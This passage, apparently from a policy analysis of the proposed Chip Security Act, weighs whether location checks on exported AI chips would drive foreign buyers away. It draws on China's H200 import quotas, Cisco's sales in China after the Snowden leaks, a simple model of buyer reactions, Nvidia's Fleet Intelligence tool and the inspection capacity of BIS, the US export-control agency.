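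MLex's *China greenlights initial Nvidia H200 orders under 70:30 purchase ratio* (2026) reported that the approval required companies to buy Nvidia and domestic chips in a fixed proportion. If the ratio counts chips, companies buying 400,000 H200s would also have to buy about 171,000 Chinese chips. Reuters' sources said officials were still deciding on the conditions, and one thought the terms were too restrictive for companies to place orders. A purchase quota helps Chinese chipmakers but does not protect data from a backdoor.

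Washington had licensed H200 sales to about ten Chinese companies by May, but Nvidia had not delivered any of the chips, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200 AI*. The first deliveries came in the summer. Every purchase needed separate approval from the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

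AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), another Reuters report, cites a July article in The Information that put likely approvals at under 200,000 chips, less than half the January figure. The Act advanced during the same months, with a unanimous committee vote in March, so a critic could argue that Beijing was reacting to it.

The way officials rationed the chips suggests otherwise. According to the same July article, they told companies to prefer Chinese processors for inference (running a finished model) but allowed them limited numbers of H200s for training. A company's most valuable property passes through the chip during training, so officials who believed that the H200 leaked secrets are unlikely to have chosen it for that job. They seem to have allowed it where Chinese chips could not yet meet the need. Inference does involve users'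 private data, so a security motive is still possible, but protecting domestic chipmakers explains the pattern better.

### Whether buyers or factories set the limit

Chinese chipmakers can sell only as many chips as they can make. Suppose their factories can make 100 chips a month and Chinese buyers want 150. If a location check makes buyers more suspicious of Nvidia and they order 30 more Chinese chips, sales stay at 100. If buyers had wanted only 70 before the check, the 30 extra orders would have raised sales to 100. The check's effect on Chinese chip sales in its first year or two therefore depends on whether Chinese factories already have more orders than they can fill.

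Much of the evidence suggests that Chinese companies still need Western chips. Factories in China lack the best equipment and enough high-bandwidth memory, while demand for computing power is growing very fast. AsiaOne reports that by the end of October 2026, dealers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (roughly $900,000) for a server with eight H200s. That was about three times the price a year earlier, even though the H200 is no longer Nvidia's best chip. Blackwell servers, which no Chinese company may legally import, cost more than 20 million yuan.

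ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have also ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that complies with American export rules. At list price, the orders come to more than $35 billion, nearly 15 times what Nvidia earned from licensed Hopper sales to China in its October quarter. If Nvidia fills them, its sales in China will recover strongly. The three companies would be unlikely to order so many Nvidia cards if they had plenty of good Chinese chips.

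These prices and orders show a general shortage of computing power, which Beijing partly causes by restricting imports. High H200 prices don't prove that Huawei has sold out of its own chips.

This account doesn't easily explain the quota either. Officials wouldn't need a quota if companies already wanted more Chinese chips than they could get, so the 70:30 ratio suggests that officials expected companies to buy too few. Perhaps Huawei's best chips are scarce while weaker designs go unsold. Officials may also have wanted to guarantee future orders so that factories would expand. Huawei's chip delivery times would help settle this, but the company does not publish them.

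Production probably limits sales of the better Chinese chips, the ones that could replace Nvidia's. If so, extra distrust would lead China to make few or no additional chips at first. It could lead to more later, because a company with several years of orders can more easily raise money for a new factory. Building and equipping a factory usually takes at least two years, so if the location check began at the end of 2027, factories built in response might start production around 2030. They would also need foreign equipment that the MATCH Act would make harder to get.

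Software could change sooner, because it doesn't depend on factories. A Chinese company that decides in 2028 that American chips are too risky can immediately assign engineers to make its models run well on Huawei's hardware. Much of that work makes it easier for the next company to switch. If location checks speed up the switch to Chinese chips, I expect it to happen mainly through software, and analysts who only count chips would miss it for several years.

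### American equipment sales after Snowden

In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden, a contractor, had taken from the National Security Agency. The documents described extensive American spying, some of it with technology companies' help. Cisco, an American maker of the routers and switches that direct internet traffic, had a large rival in China, so its sales there are the obvious place to check whether the disclosures hurt American companies.

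The table shows changes from a year earlier. The figures for the two quarters after the leaks began come from Wolf Street's *NSA Spying Crushes US Tech Companies in Emerging Markets* (2013), and those for a quarter two years later come from Vanian's *Cisco Feels the Pain of a Weakened China Economy* (2015).

| Cisco's quarter ending | China | India |
|---|---|---|
| July 2013 | −6% | +19% |
| October 2013 | −18% | −18% |
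| October 2015 | +40% | +40% |

Cisco's figures for India fell by the same amount as those for China in October 2013 and rose by the same amount in October 2015. This suggests that its sales in both countries depended heavily on something they shared, such as the state of emerging economies, and not only on a scare and recovery in China. The comparison isn't clean, because the leaks caused anger in India too, but India had no campaign to replace Cisco with a national champion. China's 2015 recovery also started from a small base, since the country made up only 4% of Cisco's business.

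Cisco's chief executive, John Chambers, called the leaks a factor in China but said they were "not having a material impact," according to Techdirt's *Cisco Admits That Foreigners Afraid Of NSA Revelations May Have Hurt Latest* (2013). Chambers had a reason to play the problem down to investors. But Cisco's finance chief also found it hard to separate the effects of politics from those of the economy, according to Firstpost's *Snowden effect* (2013), a Reuters report. IBM's revenue in China had just fallen by 22%, which the company attributed to customers delaying purchases while Beijing prepared an economic reform plan.

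Cisco's decline in China had also started well before the leaks. Its share of sales to Chinese telecoms carriers fell from 19% in the second quarter of 2010 to 12% in the second quarter of 2013, while Huawei's rose from 56% to 64%, according to BusinessTech's *Huawei vs Cisco* (2013). The leaks began in the last month of that period. Fortune (2015) reports that the slump began soon after American officials warned against buying from Huawei in 2012, and that Cisco's Chinese business was still shrinking in early 2015, when it fell 20%. Jim Lewis, a China specialist at CSIS, told Reuters that Beijing might be retaliating for how the United States had treated Huawei.

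Government purchasing provides better evidence that the leaks mattered. In 2012 Cisco had 60 products on the list for routine purchases by China's central ministries, and by late 2014 it had none, according to Fortune's *China drops Apple, Cisco & Intel for state purchases* (2015). The number of approved foreign technology brands fell by a third. Fewer than half of the foreign brands with security-related products stayed on the list, which is consistent with a fear of spying. But the list did not bind state-owned companies, local governments or the military. An executive at a Western technology company called the security concerns a pretext for building up Chinese industry, while Tu Xinquan, a trade scholar in Beijing, said the concerns had become real for top leaders.

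CIO Dive reports that by the second quarter of 2015 Cisco had 10.8% of the Chinese router market and Huawei had 67%. Cisco's share had been more than 50% a decade earlier. These figures best fit the account of a source in Beijing's technology industry, who told BusinessTech that the government might not have changed course, but that "they now have the wind at their backs". The leaks probably sped up a decline that was already happening, but the figures can't show by how much.

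Dawn's *Despite fears, NSA revelations helping US tech industry* (2013) reports that Google and Facebook said privately that the NSA revelations had had little if any effect on them, though neither had much business in China to lose. The largest figures from the period are forecasts. *Beyond the USA Freedom Act* (2015), from ITIF, a technology think tank in Washington, repeats ITIF's 2013 estimate that American cloud companies could lose $21.5 billion to $35 billion by 2016, and predicts that the true cost will be far higher.

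### How AI chips differ from routers

Chinese buyers could replace Cisco because Huawei's equipment was already good enough and Huawei could make plenty of it. The experts Reuters interviewed in 2013 expected the scandal to do less harm in semiconductors and database software, where Chinese companies were weaker. Chinese companies are still weaker in AI chips, and the best American ones are several times as powerful as Huawei's. American AI chips are also harder to replace than routers because years of code have been written for CUDA, while routers follow standards that every manufacturer supports.

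However, buyers who have no substitute for a product may still not buy it. In 2013, a former employee of a large technology company said of customers for IBM's high-end equipment, "If they don't buy from IBM they can't buy from anyone else." Yet IBM's Chinese revenue fell by more than a fifth, perhaps because its customers could wait. Waiting is much riskier in AI, where a company that goes a year without new chips may fall behind its competitors.

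A location check also gives people less to be angry about than Snowden's documents did. Those documents described secret spying that had already happened, with companies' help. The Act would create a public requirement to show roughly where a chip is, so its effect should be smaller if buyers respond to the facts. They may not, because Chinese state media can describe a ping check as surveillance, and few customers will study the difference.

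Beijing, however, intervenes more forcefully now than it did in 2013, when executives in China told Reuters that the government had not prohibited state firms from buying Western equipment. It now decides how many H200s each company may import, so it can cut imports of foreign chips whenever Chinese ones are ready, even without a scandal. Officials' distrust would therefore matter more than it did for Cisco, and buyers' distrust less.

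Cisco's experience somewhat supports the closing-window argument. If a scare does more damage when buyers have a good substitute, a location check introduced in 2028 should drive away fewer buyers than one introduced in 2033, when Chinese chips may be much better. Critics can reply that the buyers lost in 2028 would help pay for those better chips.

### What a lost Chinese buyer costs

People who want to deny China chips lose nothing when a Chinese company refuses a trackable chip, and the refusal helps them while Chinese factories are at full capacity. If a company turns down 10,000 H200s and orders from Huawei instead, it can only get chips that another Chinese company would have bought, so China ends up with 10,000 fewer chips overall.

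That benefit would shrink as Chinese factories expanded. The money not spent on H200s could also help Huawei develop a chip that no American rule can keep from the Chinese military. Someone who cares only about denying China advanced chips should still worry about its switch to domestic ones, but should weigh that harm, which would come in the 2030s, against the smuggling that a check might prevent before then.

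For people who want lasting influence over Chinese computing, the main concern is losing Chinese buyers. Beijing is already causing most of that loss by restricting imports, and AsiaOne reports that the halt in shipments has raised doubts about the whole licensing arrangement. A location check would therefore mainly endanger sales that might otherwise resume. The January approval suggests that some sales would resume, because Beijing allowed imports when Chinese chips fell short.

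Dropping the check to protect those sales would not help much either. An H200 in Shenzhen that cannot prove its location adds to Nvidia's market share, but inspectors learn nothing from it. It might still keep Chinese programmers writing for CUDA, which is a different kind of influence. An American law can't secure both the sales and the check, though an agreement with Beijing perhaps could.

### Adding a buyer reaction to the model

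The installed-stock model can show how large the reaction would have to be before an early rule covered fewer chips than a late one. Suppose sales double every year and the rule lowers the Western share of new sales by an extra d for each year since it began. A rule that starts in 2027 doesn't lower the share that year, but lowers it by d in 2028, 2d in 2029 and so on. Multiplying each reduction by that year's sales gives the number of chips the rule no longer covers.

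| Year | Total sales | Extra loss, 2027 start | Extra loss, 2029 start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1 | 0 | No rule yet |
| 2028 | 2 | 2 × d = 2d | No rule yet |
| 2029 | 4 | 4 × 2d = 8d | 0 |
| 2030 | 8 | 8 × 3d = 24d | 8 × d = 8d |
| 2031 | 16 | 16 × 4d = 64d | 16 × 2d = 32d |
| Total | 31 | 98d | 40d |

Without any reaction, the 2027 rule would cover 18.1 units of the 2031 stock and the 2029 rule would cover 15.6. The two rules cover the same amount when:

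18.1 − 98d = 15.6 − 40d

2.5 = 58d

d ≈ 0.043, or 4.3 percentage points a year

The early rule covers more than the late rule only below 4.3 points. Above that, it covers less because it has had longer to drive buyers away by 2031, when more than half of the chips in the stock go on sale.

| Extra share lost per year (d) | Stock covered in 2031, 2027 start | Stock covered in 2031, 2029 start |
|---|---|---|
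| 0 points | 58% | 50% |
| 2 points | 52% | 48% |
| 4.3 points | 45% | 45% |
| 8 points | 33% | 40% |

Nobody has measured d, but Cisco's history gives a rough idea of how large 4.3 points would be. Cisco's share of the Chinese router market fell by about 40 points in ten years, or 4 points a year, and that includes the effects of Huawei's lower prices, industrial policy and the Snowden leaks. The model already assumes that Western chipmakers lose 10 points a year for such reasons, and d is only the loss that the location check adds. For d to reach 4.3 points, the check alone would have to reduce Western chipmakers' share across every market in the model faster than all causes together reduced Cisco's share in China. That seems unlikely, particularly as Western companies have few licensed sales left to lose in China, but a single case from another industry can't rule it out.

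For the dates that are now realistic, buyers would have to react even more strongly for the later rule to cover more. A 2028 rule covers 17.2 − 68d, which is more than a 2029 rule covers as long as d is below about 5.7 points. If total sales were flat instead of doubling, the 2027 rule would cover more than the 2029 rule however strongly buyers reacted, because the late years would no longer dominate the stock.

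The result also depends on the buyers' reaction growing every year. If the Western share fell once by a fixed amount and stayed there, both rules would cover the same share of sales from 2029 onwards, and the early rule would also cover chips sold in 2027 and 2028. The critics' argument therefore requires distrust to keep growing, as each order lost to Chinese chipmakers helps fund better chips that win the next one. This is plausible once Chinese factories can expand production, but much less so while they can't fill their existing orders.

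Delaying the rule would help only if it prevented China's reaction to location checks, and some of that reaction may have happened already. The Chinese regulator summoned Nvidia in 2025 over a bill that Congress had barely begun to discuss. If Chinese officials respond to what American lawmakers propose, waiting two years to impose the rule would leave the chips exported in that time without checks and would not win back Chinese officials' trust.

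## Buyers outside China, and whether a company's own scheme would do

Nvidia now sells almost nothing to China under licence, so if location checks reduce American companies' sales, most of the loss will come from buyers elsewhere. About 18% of the computing power added since 2022 is outside both the United States and China, according to Epoch AI's figures. If Nvidia's revenue were distributed the same way, its sales to those countries would be worth about $77 billion a year at the October quarter's rate. Losing 1% of those sales would cost $770 million a year, roughly 60 times the highest estimate for running the landmark servers, so buyers' reactions matter far more than the engineering cost.

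### What the industry fears

Mike Flynn sets out the industry's main argument in DQI's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*. He is senior vice president of the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), which represents 80 companies (Flynn 2026, *Written Testimony of Mike Flynn*). He accepts that companies may have valid commercial reasons to verify where chips are. But he argues that if Washington orders them to do it, foreign customers will conclude that the American government controls the technology. Chinese companies would then advertise their own chips as tracking-free, and buyers would have to choose between faster American chips and Chinese ones that they might think more private.

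Flynn calls allies' existing worries about American technology "unfounded", so his argument requires only that buyers believe a location check might do harm. He says some countries are replacing American software with open-source alternatives and others have banned certain American products from government use. Those examples show distrust, but none is a lost chip sale or a response to a location check. They also involve products with adequate substitutes. A government office can switch to a free word processor, but it can't get a free alternative to a Blackwell chip.

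Flynn's complaint about workload verification was stronger, at least until the June text no longer mentioned workload verification by name. A foreign bank or ministry would have good reason to keep Washington from knowing what its chips were computing.

CSIS compares the Act with the F-35, an American fighter jet that Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have decided against buying or had second thoughts about. It says their reasons were American control through the aircraft's software, rising costs and a wish for strategic autonomy. These reasons are hard to separate, and Switzerland's dispute with Washington was largely about price. An F-35 also needs American software updates and spare parts for decades, which gives Washington far more power over its owner than a ping check would. And European governments can buy a good European fighter instead.

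The comparison does show that close allies see dependence on Washington as a drawback. But their doubts about the F-35 arose without any new tracking law, so some of the distrust critics expect the Act to cause will exist whether or not it passes. CSIS expects chipmakers in countries such as France, Germany, the Netherlands and Israel to benefit, but none of those countries has a company that sells AI chips on anything like Nvidia's scale. If a Thai buyer chose an Israeli chip, American companies would lose revenue to an Israeli company, not to Huawei.

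### What foreign buyers have done

Neither ITI nor CSIS identifies a buyer who turned down an American chip because of location checks. The actions of foreign governments and companies so far have been mixed.

Buyers in the Gulf have accepted American conditions to get chips. The US Commerce Department announced in November 2025 that G42 of Abu Dhabi and Humain of Saudi Arabia could each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips if they met security and reporting requirements. Both companies were negotiating for very large orders, though, and a smaller buyer with less at stake might not accept similar conditions.

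Both sides can cite Malaysia. In May 2025 a deputy minister announced plans to deploy 3,000 Huawei Ascend processors, and the government disowned the announcement almost at once. In July Malaysia began requiring permits for exports of American AI chips. A country on the main smuggling route was therefore interested in Huawei before anyone had imposed a location check, but was also willing to help enforce American rules.

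In India, the more pressing fear is losing service. In July 2025, Microsoft cut off Nayara Energy, a refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, because of European sanctions, and restored its services after Nayara went to court. A ping check could not cut off a data centre's service, but an Indian company that remembers the episode may not trust an American promise that a location check will never become a kill switch.

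### What supporters promise buyers

Supporters such as the Foundation for American Innovation expect location checks to increase sales, because Washington could then approve exports it would otherwise refuse. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* describes two bad options for BIS. The agency can restrict exports broadly, which hinders smugglers but drives honest buyers to Chinese suppliers, or it can approve more exports and let smugglers divert more chips. If honest buyers could prove where their chips were, BIS could approve their orders and still pursue smugglers.

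Six companies that specialise in tracking sensitive goods made the same case to congressional leaders in June 2026. In their letter they promised "increased sales, faster export approvals, larger transactions", according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*, NBC News Clone's copy of an NBC News story. The signers included GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, and the story notes that they would probably profit from the new requirements.

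Chipmakers would profit from the Act's defeat because they would avoid the compliance costs, and a diverted chip earns its maker as much as any other. Anthropic competes with Chinese AI developers that want more chips. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that it left ITI in September over the group's campaign against the Act and two other chip bills. Because companies on every side have so much money at stake, none of their sales forecasts deserves much weight without evidence from buyers.

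The supporters' best evidence is from late November, when Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to buyers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Shipping AI Servers To Four Southeast Asian Nations* (2026). EconoTimes' *Nvidia asks partners to hold server shipments to Southeast Asia* (2026) traces the report to the Financial Times and calls the stop a hold, so deliveries may resume. Still, these buyers wanted American chips and could not get them because Washington was worried about who would end up using them, which is a more concrete loss than any that opponents attribute to location checks.

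A location check would have removed only part of that worry. It addresses the risk that chips will be diverted, but the hold followed the new remote-access rule, and a location check doesn't show who rents the chips.

Richard Rudometkin, head of global sales at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois server company with a hub in Malaysia, complained to Martin that honest customers who had already passed background checks now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance". He also worried about "vilifying an entire region". But if Nvidia's location tool could help those customers get approval, he said, "by all means, we're going to do it." He is one American seller speaking for Malaysian customers. His main concern was delay, and he did not suggest that they would refuse to be tracked.

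Supporters promise looser controls in return for location checks, but the Act asks Commerce only for recommendations on loosening them. Congress could make the promise more credible by setting a deadline for deciding licence applications from buyers whose existing chips had passed the checks.

### From an optional tool to a condition of business

Nvidia already has its own scheme, Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia announced it as an optional service in December 2025 and stressed that its chips contained no "hardware tracking technology". The service became generally available in May 2026. By early November, cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to register with it to become official Nvidia partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, which relays a Bloomberg report. On 30 November Nvidia extended the requirement to all non-American neoclouds.

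The tool went from optional to compulsory for these customers in less than a year, without a new law. Political pressure probably helped, since Nvidia made its announcement the day before Jensen Huang's closed-door interview in the House and three days before his Senate hearing, according to the schedule in IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026).

Besides the power, temperature and activity data described earlier, the program on the customer's servers reports hardware errors, network problems and software versions to Nvidia. According to Nvidia, once a day or on request, the chip also signs a measurement of its firmware with a built-in certificate, and Nvidia's service compares the measurement with the expected value. This check shows that the chip is genuine and that nobody has altered its firmware, but not where the chip is.

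Nvidia's documents are much vaguer about location. In the *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*, the customer assigns each server to a "compute zone", which can be a data centre, a state or a country. A new server appears as "Unassigned" until the customer assigns it. The guide does not mention measuring a server's position. Yet PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*, citing Reuters, describes a feature that can indicate which country a chip is in.

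It matters a great deal which of these BIS receives. If the owner of the Blackwell rack in Shanghai installed the program and assigned the rack to a zone called Johor, the rack could pass the firmware check every day, because its chips are genuine. Only a measured delay would reveal that the rack was too far from Singapore to be in Johor.

Nvidia can also sign a customer's inventory report. Nvidia's *Reports* recommends signed reports for audits and regulatory compliance. Anyone can use an open-source program to confirm that a report came from Nvidia's service and that nobody has changed it since. But if the location in the report is the customer's own label, the signature proves only that Nvidia received the label. Nvidia could fix this by including in the report the measured delay and the distance it implies.

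The customer and Nvidia both see the data Fleet Intelligence collects. The documents describe customers downloading reports to give to an auditor. They do not mention a direct feed to BIS, which should reassure buyers who worry about the US government. The trade group TechNet warns that foreign governments may treat remote verification as a threat to their control over data. That objection applies more to Fleet Intelligence than to a simple ping, because it continuously sends operating data to an American company.

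Customers also choose how long the service keeps their data. The default is 365 days, so an investigator who arrived two years after a sale might find no record of the first year. BIS could avoid this by collecting a signed report every quarter.

### Whom the tool leaves out

The new requirement covers cloud providers like Megaspeed. Smugglers more often use shell companies and distributors, which could escape the requirement because they are not cloud providers. Ordinary companies, universities and government agencies that run their own chips could escape it too. Fleet Intelligence cannot verify Hopper chips, and it does not cover chips from AMD or Google.

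The tool covers about 100,000 chips, fewer than Megaspeed alone had imported by November 2025. Coverage will grow as more neoclouds comply, but the tool can list only the servers that a customer enrols. A neocloud that received 10,000 chips could enrol 8,000 and sell the rest. Nvidia would have to compare the list with sales records to notice, and many of those records belong to the server makers that buy its chips and resell them.

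Nvidia says it will keep visiting customers' sites after delivery, which could reveal missing chips, as its visits to Megaspeed did. But the next shipment would be much easier to stop if someone learned within weeks that chips were not replying to location checks.

### More inspectors instead

ITI would rather see the government give BIS more money and staff than make companies track chips. CSIS also wants more officers in places that chips pass through, such as Malaysia, Hong Kong and the United Arab Emirates, along with better analysis of trade data and joint investigations with foreign customs agencies. None of these measures would change the chips themselves, so they would give Huawei little to use in marketing its own chips as an alternative.

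In fiscal year 2025, officers posted abroad carried out about 1,620 checks, or 135 each if 12 officers did all of them. At the same rate, the 65 officers in the 2027 budget request could make nearly 8,800 checks a year. If a tenth of those concerned AI chips, BIS could visit roughly 220 sites four times a year.

That would be a big improvement, and it might be enough for the largest data centres in Southeast Asia, but not for following every reseller. The replica servers in the Company-1 case also show that a visit can mislead. Visits would still face the trust problem, since some buyers would rather answer a ping than let an American official into the building.

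ITI is right that BIS needs more staff, but enlarging BIS makes more sense alongside location checks than in place of them. Checks that flag 500 suspicious buyers achieve little if BIS can investigate only 20, and 65 officers would waste fewer visits if they had a list of missing chips.

### What a law would add

| | Chip Security Act, June 2026 text | Nvidia's scheme | Larger BIS |
|---|---|---|---|
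| Coverage | Listed AI chips from any designer, once exported | Nvidia chips at non-American neoclouds | Only the sites that officers visit |
| Who judges the result | Commerce, or auditors and companies it accepts | Nvidia | Government officers |
| What could end it | A waiver or a new law | A decision by Nvidia | A budget cut |
| What a foreign buyer sees | An American legal requirement | A supplier's condition, linked to American audits | A visit from an American official |

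The company scheme's biggest weakness is its lack of independence. Nvidia makes the chip, sells it, runs the service that checks it and signs the report. It has created a board committee to oversee export compliance and plans to hire a chief compliance officer who will report to both the chief executive and the board. These changes should help. But the chief executive is again Huang, whom the board reinstated on 23 November, and an independent investigation into reports that a foreign intelligence effort targeted him is continuing, according to IANS. Whatever the investigation finds, an outside body that earned nothing from chip sales, as CSET recommends, would be a more convincing judge.

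Another of Nvidia's rules shows how a company's standard can differ from a government's. At the start of November, Nvidia was telling its data-centre partners to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese firms, according to *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (Stan, 2026). In a data centre with 10,000 H100s, that would leave up to 4,900 for Chinese customers. Commerce's remote-access rule, announced two weeks later, generally requires a licence once Chinese customers use about 760. Nvidia now backs legislation to give that rule a firmer legal basis. In its paragraph on Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia asks for no such law, so it could loosen the Fleet Intelligence requirement when Congress loses interest.

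A company's commercial choice and a government mandate look less different to buyers than ITI suggests. Nvidia has told foreign neoclouds that they must use its tool and that the tool is for BIS audits. A cloud company in Kuala Lumpur might reasonably conclude that the US government is behind that requirement, and Huawei can already advertise its chips as free of tracking. Nvidia's scheme has therefore probably done most of the damage to neoclouds' trust that critics expect from the Act.

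Nvidia's requirement doesn't cover buyers such as a German carmaker or an Indian university, so a law would place a new burden on them. The Commerce Department could limit the harm by letting such buyers use inspections instead of ping checks.

Nvidia's scheme has brought a smaller share of the benefits of location checks than of the drawbacks, because it leaves out shell companies and Nvidia doesn't promise in its public documents to measure where chips are. A law would add most if it covered those buyers and required failed checks to be reported to someone other than the seller. It would do little more than make the scheme permanent if Commerce simply accepted signed Fleet Intelligence reports from the neoclouds already using the tool.

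Sales over the next year should test the trust argument better than any forecast. Neoclouds in Southeast Asia face Nvidia's tool, new licences and a hold on shipments, so a fall in their orders would be hard to interpret. Neoclouds in Europe and India face the tool but not the special licence requirement for the five countries. If they keep buying Nvidia chips, the fear that tracking drives customers away will look exaggerated, but if they start ordering from Huawei or a European designer and give the tool as their reason, critics will have an example of a lost sale, which they don't have now.
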